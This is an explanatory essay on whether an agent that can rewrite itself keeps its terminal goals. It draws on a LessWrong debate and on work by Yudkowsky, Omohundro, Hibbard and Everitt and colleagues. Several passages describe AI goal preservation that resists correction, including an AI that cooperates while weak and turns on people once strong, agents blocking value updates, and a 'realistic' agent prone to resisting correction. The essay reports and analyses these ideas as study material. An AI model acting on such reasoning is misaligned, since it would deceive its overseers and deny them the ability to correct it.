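# Whether terminal goals survive self-modification because they do not conflict with other goals

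## The claim and the terms it uses

An agent that can rewrite its own workings can also rewrite its goals. Writers on artificial intelligence and on rational choice disagree about whether it would leave its goals as they are, trade them for easier ones, or keep some and drop the rest. People who give an AI system its goals would want to know whether good goals would survive the system's improvements to itself, and whether it might ever abandon bad ones they gave it by accident.

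The claim is mostly about *terminal goals*, also called final or intrinsic goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. An *instrumental goal* is one the agent wants because it helps achieve something else. In August 2023, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, proposed that certain goals would probably end up terminal because they don't conflict with any others. The commenter's examples were being happy and being a utility maximiser, which is, roughly, an agent that always picks the action it rates highest.

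### How the claim came up

On 6 August 2023 the economist Robin Hanson published an article in the online magazine Quillette arguing that future human-level AIs are our descendants, and that people should not fight them for being strange. He described the worried side as believing that an AI might suddenly explode in abilities "and just as fast change its priorities". A LessWrong user replied in *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* that this reverses the argument for AI catastrophe, in which the AI's values differ from ours from the start because nobody knows how to build an AI that shares them. Once the AI controls its own values, the argument goes, "it will not change its goals", and it will act to stop anyone else from changing them. The user treated this claim as settled, citing the forum's own wiki.

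One commenter thought the claim was false. The commenter wrote that an AI, like a person, can and will modify its goals under some circumstances, such as when it finds out that its current goals are impossible. The commenter also argued that how undesirable it would be to pursue different goals is a matter of degree, which the agent could roughly measure, so nobody can rule out the change in advance.

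A second commenter saw a confusion here between giving up a terminal goal and picking up a new instrumental one. People who are unhappy, and who can see no way of becoming happy, do not conclude that they should stop wanting happiness. They do conclude that they should quit their jobs, sometimes with no idea how unemployment will help. (Another participant pointed out that some descriptions of Stoicism and Buddhism come close to recommending the thing that people supposedly never do. The second commenter conceded the exception.)

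The first commenter agreed about happiness, and argued that wanting to be happy is "pretty much equivalent to being a utility-maximizer". An agent that tried to give it up would therefore run into something like a contradiction, and agents that are not yet utility maximisers would probably turn themselves into them for the sake of consistency. The commenter then made the claim examined here, that being happy, or being a utility maximiser, "will probably end up being a terminal goal" because these are "unlikely to conflict with any other goals". The commenter did not apply this to every goal, and questioned why an agent would insist on keeping a goal fixed if it concerned only the external world and not the agent's own inner workings.

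A third commenter objected that being unlikely to conflict with other values is not what separates terminal from instrumental values. The first commenter partly conceded, replying that terminal values are the ones least likely to change once an agent has them, but that this is one property they may have and might not be enough to define them.

Within a few comments the participants were using "terminal" in at least two ways, so it helps to look at where the forum's usage comes from.

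### Ends, means and expected utility

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives the example of a person who wants chocolate. They need to drive to the supermarket to get it, so they put their car keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at that supermarket. They take the keys out again and phone for a chocolate pizza. The news ended their desires for the keys, the car and the trip, which were all instrumental, but not their desire for chocolate.

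(Yudkowsky says "values" where the commenters mostly say "goals". Nothing here turns on the difference.)

His first attempt at a definition is that instrumental values are desirable strictly on condition of their anticipated consequences, and terminal values are desirable without that condition. He then finds a hole in it. Suppose you want to save your sister's life, and you learn that saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. You would not save her. It hardly follows that you only ever wanted her alive as a means to something. A terminal goal can lose to a bigger consideration and still be terminal, and plain English is not good at expressing this, so Yudkowsky moves to a small formal model with four parts:

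- a list of possible outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies);
- a list of possible actions (give her penicillin, don't);
- a *utility function* $U$, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies);
- a conditional probability function $P$, which gives the chance of each outcome for each action.

The *expected utility* of an action is then the sum, over all the outcomes, of how good each one is multiplied by how likely the action makes it:

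$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} U(O) \times P(O \mid A)$$

In Yudkowsky's example, the sister has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving the penicillin therefore has an expected utility of $1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, and withholding it has an expected utility of $1 \times 0.3 + 0 \times 0.7 = 0.3$, so the agent gives it. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility is a *utility maximiser*.

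The terminal goals in this model are whatever the utility function rewards. The model has no instrumental goals because each action leads directly to an outcome. They appear once the model represents chains of causes, where some state B reliably leads to a state C that the agent wants, and the agent can save effort by aiming for B. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as only a shortcut in the calculation, to be discarded whenever B stops leading to C. *Terminal vs instrumental*, a LessWrong reference page, makes a similar distinction, defining a terminal preference as one that the agent derives locally, without looking at further consequences.

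Instrumental goals therefore depend on beliefs. Suppose the agent comes to believe that the sister is allergic, so that she has only a 0.1 chance with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The agent will now try as hard to prevent the injection as it previously tried to give it, even though its utility function has not changed.

An AI's behaviour can change drastically while its utility function stays the same. The post that criticised Hanson describes an AI that cooperates with people while it is weak, because that is the best way to achieve its goals, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. One commenter suggested that Hanson may have meant roughly this when he wrote about an AI changing its priorities, but worded it loosely. If so, he and his critic disagreed less than they seemed to.

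### A happy agent and a maximising agent

Yudkowsky's essay also contains a warning that applies to the two examples in the claim, although he wrote it sixteen years earlier and about something else. He imagines a philosopher who says that we all care only about our own states of mind, and that a mother helps her son for the happiness it gives her. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she still valued that choice above the others.

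The philosopher's opening statement concerns outcomes, and amounts to saying that the mother's utility function gives points only for her own mental states. If that were so, she would be rather unlikely to die for anyone. The fallback concerns actions, and amounts to saying that she took the option with the highest expected utility, which in this model is true of every choice anyone makes. Yudkowsky calls the move from one to the other a type error, a programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of data. You can't infer which outcomes an agent values from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

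"Being happy" could be an outcome that a utility function rewards. "Being a utility maximiser" describes how an agent chooses, whether it wants happiness or paperclips. The first commenter treated the two as nearly the same goal, which requires an extra premise. The commenter later supplied one, saying that happiness results from satisfying one's goals, whatever they are. But then an agent that wanted only to be happy would need some other goal before it had anything to be happy about.

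These terms describe an idealised agent. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise models an advanced AI's goal system as a utility function over states of affairs, and explicitly sets aside the reinforcement learning agents of its day, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward. Yudkowsky does not claim that people fit the model neatly. He thinks the human brain barely distinguishes ends from means, and that finding out which of one's values are terminal is slow and error-prone. Someone who wants to ban guns may need a moment to notice that they want this in order to reduce crime, and another to notice that they want less crime in order to protect human lives.

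### Self-modification and goal conflict

*Self-modification* is an agent's deliberate change to its own workings, including its goals. This excludes slow drift, and it excludes changes that come through beliefs, as when learning that penicillin is dangerous changes what a person tries to do. One participant in the LessWrong thread remarked that anybody who dislikes having their values altered had better avoid school, work, travel and relationships. Another accepted that doing anything at all brings some drift, but compared turning a paperclip maximiser into a helper of humanity to neurosurgery and brainwashing. Self-modification is closer to neurosurgery than to drift, except that the agent performs it on itself.

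In the model, editing a goal is an action like any other, with outcomes and probabilities. The agent can have a preference about it because, as the first commenter pointed out, a utility function over the whole world also covers the agent, which is part of that world. The formula does not specify whether to score the edit with the agent's current utility function or the one it would have afterwards.

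An agent deciding whether to edit its own goals always has some goals already, so it has a stake in the decision. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, makes this point about AI systems that are supposed to learn their values as they go. A system with no values would have no motivation to do anything, including learn, so it must start with some, and most values would lead it to block any further update.

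*Goal conflict* occurs when doing more for one goal means doing less for another. *The ways values interact* gives the example of a teacher who grades on a curve, which makes students compete for the top marks. That competition may undermine something else the teacher is trying to achieve. Whether goals conflict depends on circumstances as well as on the goals. For example, collecting stamps and making paperclips do not conflict until the agent has only one free hour to spend on both.

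Varied goals are easy to mistake for conflicting ones. The second commenter gave the example of someone who sets out to learn about nutrition, app design and physical exercise. The goals look scattered, but all three help the person build a health app.

The claim also concerns only conflicts inside a single agent. The LessWrong post describes hypothetical children, engineered with alien technology, who care about nothing except building pyramids to the sun god Ra. They eat and drink only so that they can keep building, and they would enslave everybody else to get more pyramids built. These children would be in conflict with the rest of humanity, but their own goals would not conflict, since they have one terminal goal and all their other goals serve it. If goals last because they don't conflict with the agent's other goals, the goal of building pyramids is at least as likely to last as the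 goal of happiness, which is probably not what the first commenter wanted to show.

### What the claim runs together

The claim combines answers to three questions: which goals count as terminal, which goals last, and why they last.

Whether a goal is wanted for its own sake is separate from whether it lasts. A person might want chocolate purely for its own sake in March and lose the taste for it by June. Another might want money from the age of twenty until death, but only for what it buys. If "terminal" means "wanted for its own sake", the desire for chocolate was terminal for as long as it existed. If it means something closer to "hard to dislodge", the desire for money is a better candidate. The first commenter was willing to use the word in that second sense, suggesting that self-preservation and gathering resources deserve the label more than the goals they supposedly serve. Participants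 in a later LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* were still arguing over the word. One objected to using "terminal goal" for anything weaker than the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder.

The third commenter's objection was about the meaning of "terminal", but the first commenter's answer was about durability, so both could have been right.

Even if people agreed on what the claim means and how durable terminal goals are, they could still disagree about why those goals last. A goal might persist because nothing conflicts with it, because the agent defends it, or because the agent cannot access the part of itself that holds the goal. Happiness is an awkward test case because people who favor different explanations can all expect the wish for happiness to persist. A terminal goal that constantly obstructs the agent's other goals would be a better test.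 It should be at risk if goals survive through lack of conflict, but about as safe as the rest if agents defend whatever they currently want.

There are three main positions. The first, the no-conflict argument, is that a goal will last as a terminal goal if it is unlikely to conflict with the agent's other goals. Being happy and being a utility maximiser are therefore strong candidates, and goals about the external world are weaker ones. The standard rival account is that an agent will try to keep nearly any terminal goal, because it judges each proposed change by its current goals, and a future self with different goals would do less to achieve them. The third position is that an agent can abandon a goal without making a mistake in reasoning, so rationality alone does not require it to keep the goal.

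## The case that goals last when they fit with other goals

The commenter who made the claim never set it out as an argument. The parts appear in half a dozen replies under *Problems with Robin Hanson’s Quillette Article On AI*, often in answer to an objection about something else. Put together as charitably as possible, they run like this:

1. A capable agent will revise a goal if it finds that the goal is impossible, or brittle (so rigid that even a slight departure from it counts as a disaster), or at odds with something it values more.
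2. A goal that stays compatible with the agent's other goals, however those change, escapes this pressure.
3. Being happy and being a utility maximiser are compatible with any other goals, because an agent achieves them by achieving the others.
4. So an agent that has one of these goals will probably keep it while its other goals come and go.

Compatibility with other goals removes only the last of the three reasons for revising a goal. A wish to have met Napoleon might conflict with no other goal, but it would still be impossible to fulfill. On the commenter's account, happiness avoids the other two reasons because it is the satisfaction of one's goals. The commenter therefore calls it a "self-referential goal" and thinks people count it as terminal only for this reason.

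Suppose the agent with one free hour for stamps and paperclips also wants happiness in this sense. Happiness doesn't compete with either goal, since the agent gets some whichever it pursues. If it tires of stamps and takes up birdwatching, it will get its happiness from that instead. It can be happy as long as it can achieve any of its other goals. Much the same is true of being a utility maximiser, since the agent can keep maximising even if its utility function changes completely.

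(If happiness means a pleasant feeling instead, it can compete for the free hour like anything else.)

An agent can have no reason to revise a goal and still have no reason to keep it. For example, if the goal of happiness always favors the same choices as the agent's other goals, deleting it would not change any choice. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that goals persist unless something changes them. That seems reasonable for an agent that finds modifying itself difficult or risky.

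The commenter also accepts that agents try to preserve their goals, and adds only that agents will make those goals easier to preserve by making them more achievable, more robust to change, and more compatible with the goals they value most. This makes the position more plausible but less distinctive, because it attributes some of the goals' durability to the agent defending them.

The commenter conceded that compatibility might not be enough to define terminal values, and limited the argument to agents at or above roughly human level, which can reflect on what they want. Some of these agents will refuse to change, like an imaginary maker of green paperclips that cares too much about green to switch to blue. The commenter also admitted to understanding the terms "terminal" and "instrumental" in a new way.

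### Brittle goals and outside pressure

The commenter argues that new goals can be more or less undesirable to an agent. An agent that found even the smallest change unacceptable would, in the commenter's view, have "a very brittle utility function", with sudden jumps in it, and would almost certainly want to make it smoother.

The part about degree is right, and a short proof shows why. Suppose an agent with utility function $U$ considers replacing it with $U'$, and the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any outcome. Let $a$ be the action that is best by $U$, and $a'$ the action that is best by $U'$. Then

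$$EU(a') \geq EU'(a') - \varepsilon \geq EU'(a) - \varepsilon \geq EU(a) - 2\varepsilon$$

If an edit to an agent's goals changes no outcome's score by more than $\varepsilon$, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by its original measure. For example, if it scores outcomes out of 100 and the edit moves no score by more than one point, it can't lose more than two points. This assumes that the edit doesn't itself change what each action leads to, for instance by changing how other people treat the agent. So the statement that an AI "will not change its goals" is too strong if it means that every edit would be a catastrophe. But the agent would still need to gain something in return for even a small loss.

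The part about smoothing is weaker, because it conflates a jump in how bad it is to have different goals with a jump in how much the agent values different outcomes. The second kind of jump is ordinary. In Yudkowsky's example, the value is 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies, with nothing in between.

An agent with jumps of this second kind also has no obvious reason to remove them. For example, a collector might give 100 points to a complete set of 100 stamps and no points to anything less. Smoothing out the jump would mean giving one point per stamp. Offered a choice between 99 stamps for certain and a 90% chance of the full set (otherwise nothing), the smoothed collector would take the 99 stamps, because 99 points is more than the gamble's expected 90. By the original measure, the 99 stamps are worth nothing and the gamble is worth 90 points. A collector who foresaw this would keep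 the original utility function.

Later in the discussion, the commenter gave a better reason for softening a goal. An agent may make a mild change to its goal to avoid having a drastic one forced on it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a stronger rival will overwrite the agent's goal, leading to an outcome worth 0 by the agent's current goal, and a 70% chance of an outcome worth 100. Its expected utility is 70. If it could guarantee an outcome worth 80 by changing its goal to one the rival will tolerate, it should do so.

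Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have an instrumental drive to modify its utility function so that it can better cooperate, bargain, make promises and threats, and resist or engage in blackmail. These benefits depend on other agents being able to observe the utility function at least partly. Miller et al. see a tension with the *orthogonality thesis*, roughly the view that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because the AGI's intelligence would influence which modifications it made.

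This supports the premise that agents sometimes revise their goals, and it fits the commenter's view of utility maximisers fairly well, since the agent edits what it maximises and then keeps maximising. It gives less support to the idea that an agent's goals last because they are compatible with each other. The pressure to change comes from other agents, so even a machine with only one goal, and so no goal conflict, would face it. The agent also changes its goal because doing so serves the goal it has now, so someone who thinks agents defend their goals could accept all of these cases.

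### An unattainable goal

Another participant asked the commenter what kind of value about the external world is best satisfied by changing that same value. The commenter gave the example of an agent that values some state X much more than a similar state. The agent then discovers that X has almost no chance of coming about, while the similar state is almost certain if the agent aims for it. The agent may start to wonder why it values X so much more than something it can get, and may end up valuing the similar state more.

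The commenter gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose X is worth 100 and has a probability of 0.001 if the agent tries for it, while the neighbour is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.99. The revision makes X worth 10 and the neighbour worth 100. For simplicity, a failed attempt is worth nothing.

| Situation | Expected utility of trying for X | Expected utility of trying for the neighbour |
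|---|---|---|
| Now, by the original values | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| X becomes 50% likely, by the original values | 50 | 9.9 |
| X becomes 50% likely, by the revised values | 5 | 99 |

The agent already pursues the neighbour, by 9.9 to 0.1, without changing any goal. Its love of X doesn't affect its actions unless the chance of X rises above 9.9%, at which point it would switch to X. So the revision gains it nothing now.

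The revision may lead to a worse outcome later. If X becomes 50% likely, because of a new technology or because the agent had been wrong about the odds, an agent with the original values would pursue X, while the revised agent would stay with the neighbour. By the original measure, the revised agent would get an expected 9.9 instead of an expected 50. Even if there is only a 1% chance of X becoming this likely, the revision has an expected loss of about 0.4 and no benefit to offset it.

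The revision changes only the scoring, and the agent still pursues the same state with the same chance of success. The revision looks attractive because the new scoring makes the agent's expected utility seem to rise from 9.9 to 99.

If X is permanently impossible, revaluing it loses nothing by the original measure, so a tiny convenience, such as no longer having to check on X, could be reason enough to do it. Agents would plausibly drop some impossible goals this way, but they would have to be sure the goals were impossible. The commenter's agent has "uncertainty in nearly all aspects of its cognition and world-modeling", which is a good reason for it not to be sure that X is impossible.

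### Learning what one values

The commenter instead suggested that an agent unsure about the world may also be unsure about its own values. It might decide that X and the neighbour are the same thing, or that it "actually" valued the neighbour and X had only seemed like what it should value.

This would be learning what one values, which works differently from changing it. Suppose the agent is 60% confident that it values X at 100 and the neighbour at 10, and 40% confident of the reverse. Its best estimates are then 64 for X and 46 for the neighbour. It examines its own workings and past choices and becomes 90% confident that it valued the neighbour more, so the estimates move to 19 and 91. If X later becomes easy to reach, the agent will still prefer the neighbour, and it gives up nothing provided the evidence was good. There was already a fact about what it valued before it looked, and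 its estimates are now more accurate.

Elsewhere in the discussion, two participants drew nearly the same distinction. One imagined somebody who thinks setting fire to everything is good, but stops thinking so after learning what fire does to ecosystems. The other replied that this would be a change of beliefs rather than values. In the commenter's example, the beliefs that change are about the agent itself.

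The agent has learned only that X is out of reach, which is a fact about the world and not evidence about whether the agent values X. A climber who learns that a mountain is closed has not learned that she never wanted to climb it. There could be an exception if the agent knows that its values came from a training process that only rewarded reachable states. It should then doubt its belief that it values an unreachable one, but mostly because of what it knows about the training.

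An agent can check its conclusion by imagining the odds reversed, with X easy and the neighbouring goal nearly hopeless. If it would then have decided that it had valued X all along, its conclusion depends on which goal is easier to achieve, and is probably very weak evidence of what it values.

The reply also creates a problem for the argument. If the agent discovers that it never valued X so highly, it has corrected a mistake about itself rather than given up a terminal goal, so the example no longer supports the premise that agents revise goals they find impossible. If the agent did value X and then stopped, the example supports the premise, but the agent's original values gave it no reason to stop.

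The difference may matter less to people who have to live with the agent. A forum post, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), imagines a future system called SuperClaude that starts out helpful, harmless and honest. It may try to understand its goals better in order to achieve them, which the post treats as a risk. Such a system could sincerely conclude that its goals were never quite what its developers thought they were.

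### Sour grapes

People adjust their wants to what they can get, and philosophers have asked when it is rational to do so. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. Elster calls a desire that has adapted to what is available an *adaptive preference*.

The fox in the fable wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton describes a better case for the theory, in which the fox stops wanting the grapes, or even comes to want not to eat them. This fox makes no mistake and has no unsatisfied desire. Holton writes that if satisfying desires is all that matters, changing the desire to fit the world should be just as good as changing the world to fit the desire.

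That is close to what the commenter needs. Elster, though, uses the fox as an objection to the utilitarian idea that society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. In his chapter on sour grapes, he points out that, for a utilitarian, keeping the fox away from the grapes would involve no loss of welfare, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox only thinks so because he is convinced he won't get any, so it would be odd to cite his preference as a justification for keeping them from him.

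Elster is less critical of people who reshape their desires on purpose, which he calls *character planning*. Stoics and Buddhists may want their desires to fit the world, and acting on that wish does not seem irrational. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes has no such plan, and his desires change "behind his back".

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks that Elster is right to separate the two kinds of preference change but doesn't explain what separates them. Colburn's own answer is *covert influence*, which is influence that would no longer explain the preference if the person knew about it. The fox can't think "I believe these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing it. The difference can't be that only the fox's change has a cause, since both do, or that the fox's change is unconscious, since people form most of their preferences unconsciously,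 including the desire to eat when hungry, and nobody objects to that.

The same test is awkward for the commenter's agent, which notices that X is unattainable and concludes that it really valued the neighbouring goal. If the agent knows that it reached this conclusion because X is unattainable, it can't easily regard the conclusion as a discovery about its values. If it doesn't know, it is in the same position as the fox, but an agent that can read and rewrite its own workings should find it hard to remain unaware of the cause.

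The agent could still change openly, as the Buddhist does. Suppose it places a value of 5 on having only desires that it can probably satisfy. Revaluing the neighbour then gains it 5, for an expected loss of about 0.4, so it should go ahead. Elster's work helps the argument by showing that agents can rationally let go of unattainable goals if they also want their desires to fit the world. But that is an extra goal, which many humans may have but a paperclip maximiser would lack unless something put it there.

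The higher-level desire also shouldn't automatically win. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires. Friedman doubts that suppressing the wish about the dishes would make her more autonomous. The desire about her desires may be the one that her upbringing forced on her.

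In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster says his earlier work was too enthusiastic about character planning, in which people choose their own characters. Some states are impossible to reach by aiming at them. Holton's examples include Stendhal, who wanted to be natural, and insomniacs, who stay awake by trying to sleep. An AI that could edit itself might get around the insomniac's problem, which arises only from how human bodies work. It would have more trouble with Stendhal's, because trying to be natural defeats itself for an AI as much as for a person.

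None of this supports the premise that compatible goals last. Elster explains why desires shift, and the desires that shift most easily end up compatible with everything. Holton, summarising Elster, argues that if people's preferences adapted without end, anything we did would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them couldn't guide our choices. A goal of being happy that any other goal can satisfy similarly gives no guidance.

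### Fitting ends together

The philosopher Henry Richardson comes closer to the commenter's picture of an agent adjusting its goals to one another. Richardson (1994) argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* that we can determine our ends rationally, including the final ones. Garver's review of the book lists some maxims of the long tradition that Richardson opposes, such as that we deliberate only about means, and that reason is the slave of the passions. If these maxims were true, an agent could reason about how to get chocolate but never about whether to want it.

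*Rational Deliberation of Ends* draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to describe how people might reason about their ends. A person starts with a vague end and makes it more specific. To avoid doing this arbitrarily, they choose the specification that makes all their ends fit together best, helped by a trained perception of their situation.

Suppose a doctor wants to be devoted to her patients and also wants to be a good mother, and the two goals conflict on most evenings. She could rank one above the other, or give one up. Or she could work out what devotion to her patients requires. Perhaps it means that she will always be responsible for their care, but that a colleague she trusts can take the calls four nights a week. She then keeps both goals and understands one of them in more detail.

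If this way of reasoning is sound, a terminal goal's poor fit with other goals can be a rational reason to revise it, even though the agent wants that goal for its own sake. This is probably the best philosophical support for the commenter's first premise. It also answers an objection to the premise, that an agent could revise a terminal goal only by mistake or for the sake of another goal it values more. The doctor is trying to make sense of the ends she has, and she may not have a larger goal.

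But specification usually leaves the goal in place. The doctor's devotion to her patients conflicted with something else she cared about. If the no-conflict argument were right, this should have put her devotion at risk, but it survived in a more specific form. If agents handled most conflicts as she does, goals that conflict might last about as well as goals that don't, though their content would change more.

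The vaguest goals would then change the most, and "being happy" is among the vaguest. Aristotle's ultimate end was *eudaimonia*, often translated as "happiness", and *Rational Deliberation of Ends* reads his *Nicomachean Ethics* as establishing and elaborating an ultimate end in this holistic way. Someone who reasoned like this might want to be happy all their life, but mean pleasure by it at twenty and raising their children well at fifty. It is hard to say whether that counts as one goal lasting or as two goals sharing a name. The commenter would presumably call it one.

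*Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a dissertation from Vanderbilt University, warns that even minor changes in circumstances can radically change which set of goals is the most coherent. An agent that always moved to the most coherent set might therefore constantly revise its goals. The dissertation's remedy would be to build in some stability over time. Coherence alone therefore can't explain why goals last, since an agent that cared only about coherence might keep very few of them.

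Coherent goals can be terrible. *Instrumental Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Intending to press the button fits well with his other attitudes. On theories that base reasons on desires, he ought to intend it, while on theories that base reasons on what is actually valuable, he presumably ought not to. Both kinds of theory can agree that he is coherent, so an appeal to fit alone would give him no reason to change his mind.

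## The case that goals last because changes are judged by present goals

On the standard account, the madman who wants a nuclear war would also keep that goal, though coherence would have little to do with it. If he considered becoming a pacifist, he would see that the change would make a nuclear war less likely, so he would decide against it.

Miller and colleagues explain the reasoning with an AGI that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. Since it hasn't switched yet, it will judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it will probably keep its old goal.

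A one-line proof makes this exact. An agent with utility function $U$ considers replacing it with $U'$. If it keeps $U$, it will take the action $a$ that is best by $U$. If it switches, it will take the action $a'$ that is best by $U'$. No action beats $a$ by $U$, so

$$EU(a') \leq EU(a)$$

The switch gains nothing by the agent's present measure, and it loses something unless $a'$ is just as good. The earlier proof about small edits put an upper limit on this loss, and this proof shows that the loss can't turn into a gain. Both proofs assume that the edit doesn't itself change what each action leads to. Most exceptions to goal preservation come from dropping that assumption.

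Yudkowsky usually illustrates the argument by imagining that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows that if he took it, he would kill people, and he doesn't want people to die. Telling him that he would be content with the killing afterwards wouldn't change his mind. The argument doesn't depend on Gandhi's goals being good, since a murderer would refuse a pill that gave him Gandhi's goals for the same reason.

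In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these drives leads almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro also discussed exceptional systems that would want to modify theirs, so his claim is weaker than the LessWrong post's unqualified claim that an AI in control of its values "will not change its goals".

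The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the same tendency *goal-content integrity*. He limited it to final goals, since an agent should revise its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists goal preservation, along with self-improvement and acquiring resources, as an instrumental goal that many different agents would share. On this account, an agent wants to keep its terminal goal because doing so helps it achieve that goal. As with any other instrumental goal, the agent can set goal preservation aside when something else would be more useful.

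### Two ways of adding up the future

Suppose $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_{t_0}$ is the rule by which the agent scores states now, and $V_t$ is the rule it will have at time $t$. An agent that judges by present goals tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\right]$$

and an agent that judges by later goals tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right]$$

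The formulas differ by one subscript. The first uses the agent's present goal to score every later state, while the second scores each day by the goal the agent has that day.

For example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips makes 10 a day and is planning for ten days. At the end of the first day, it could replace that goal with baking cakes, of which it can make 20 a day.

| How the agent scores the ten days | Keep making paperclips | Switch to cakes |
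|---|---|---|
| By present goals | 100 | 10 |
| By later goals | 100 | 190 |

Both rows describe the same two futures, one with 100 paperclips and one with 10 paperclips and 180 cakes. An agent that judges by present goals gives the cakes no points, so it keeps its goal. An agent that judges by later goals counts the fact that it will want cakes by then, so it gives each cake a point and switches.

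The second way of scoring also needs an exchange rate between goals. One point per cake and one per paperclip is an arbitrary choice. With a third of a point per cake, the total for switching would be 70, and the agent would stay with paperclips. An agent that judges by present goals uses only one scale, so it never has to make this comparison.

Under the first formula, the agent has a reason to keep its goal only if it cares about what happens after the edit. If the agent in the example planned only for the first day, it would expect 10 paperclips either way and be indifferent to the change. An agent with a goal such as "make a paperclip today" therefore has no reason to preserve that goal beyond today, even if the agent wants it entirely for its own sake.

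The first commenter in the LessWrong exchange asked why an agent would insist on keeping a goal that concerned only the external world. The formulas also provide an answer to this. The agent's later choices affect how many paperclips exist in that world, and if it stops wanting paperclips, there will be 90 fewer of them, so it has a reason to keep the goal without any special attachment to its own inner workings.

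### The Gödel machine and Hibbard's proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for the *Gödel machine* already contained a version of this argument. This hypothetical program could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that this restriction also covers the utility function. The machine would have to prove that a new utility function was useful according to its current one.

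The Gödel machine evaluates changes by its present goals because Schmidhuber designed it to. It is also more conservative than the general argument requires, since it would reject a helpful change to its goals if it couldn't find a proof that the change would help.

Hibbard wanted to know whether an agent that had no wish to delude itself might rewrite its utility function so that it would. In his model, the agent's *policy*, the rule it follows for choosing, produces two things at each step: an action, and the policy to use from then on. The value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations is

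$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

Here $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ chooses, $\pi'$ is the policy it hands over to, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The utility function $u$ has no time subscript, so the same $u$ applies to the results whatever policy the agent adopts, and judging by present goals is built into the model.

Hibbard's agent, $\pi^*$, always picks the action and next policy with the highest value. His Proposition 4 states that the next policy it picks will always be $\pi^*$ itself. The proof is by contradiction:

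1. Suppose that after some history, handing over to a different policy would be strictly better than keeping $\pi^*$.
2. Then there must be at least one possible next observation after which the other policy does better than $\pi^*$.
3. But $\pi^*$ makes the best available choice after every history, including the one that ends with that observation.
4. So the other policy can't do better there, which contradicts step 2.

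The proposition assumes that the discount $\gamma$ stays constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. That is reasonable, but it means he assumes that the agent keeps its old policy whenever a new one would be equally good.

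At least in his model, an agent that preserves its goals can still change its mind about the facts. It improves its predictions by looking back over what it has observed, and it does not have to approve a new prediction as it would a new goal.

### Agents that do and do not foresee the effects

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, noted that this result shows that an optimal agent could choose not to modify itself, but not that every optimal agent would. Some might modify themselves when both options are equally good. They also asked what the argument assumes about an agent's understanding of itself.

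At each step in the model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step. (In a parallel version, it chooses its next policy.) It can make any edit at any time, which is more than a real system could do. The exaggeration is deliberate, because a weaker agent would have fewer opportunities to modify itself.

The agent then needs a *value function*, a rule for estimating how well things will go after each choice. Everitt and colleagues compare three, which differ in which utility function scores the future and which policy the agent expects to follow.

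| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Seeks it | Caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent | Damaging itself |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Avoids harmful changes | Resisting correction |

If $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, the realistic agent at time $t$ maximises

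$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

where the subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ means that its predictions include the effects of its edits on its later choices. The ignorant agent maximises the same sum, but predicts its later choices as though it had made no edits. The hedonistic agent replaces $u_t$ with the utility function it will have just after each step, which amounts to judging by later goals.

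Their running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface would also let it type a command that gives it a new utility function, which assigns the maximum score to every situation. The hedonistic agent would use the command, but the realistic agent wouldn't, because a future self that scored every result the same would win fewer games.

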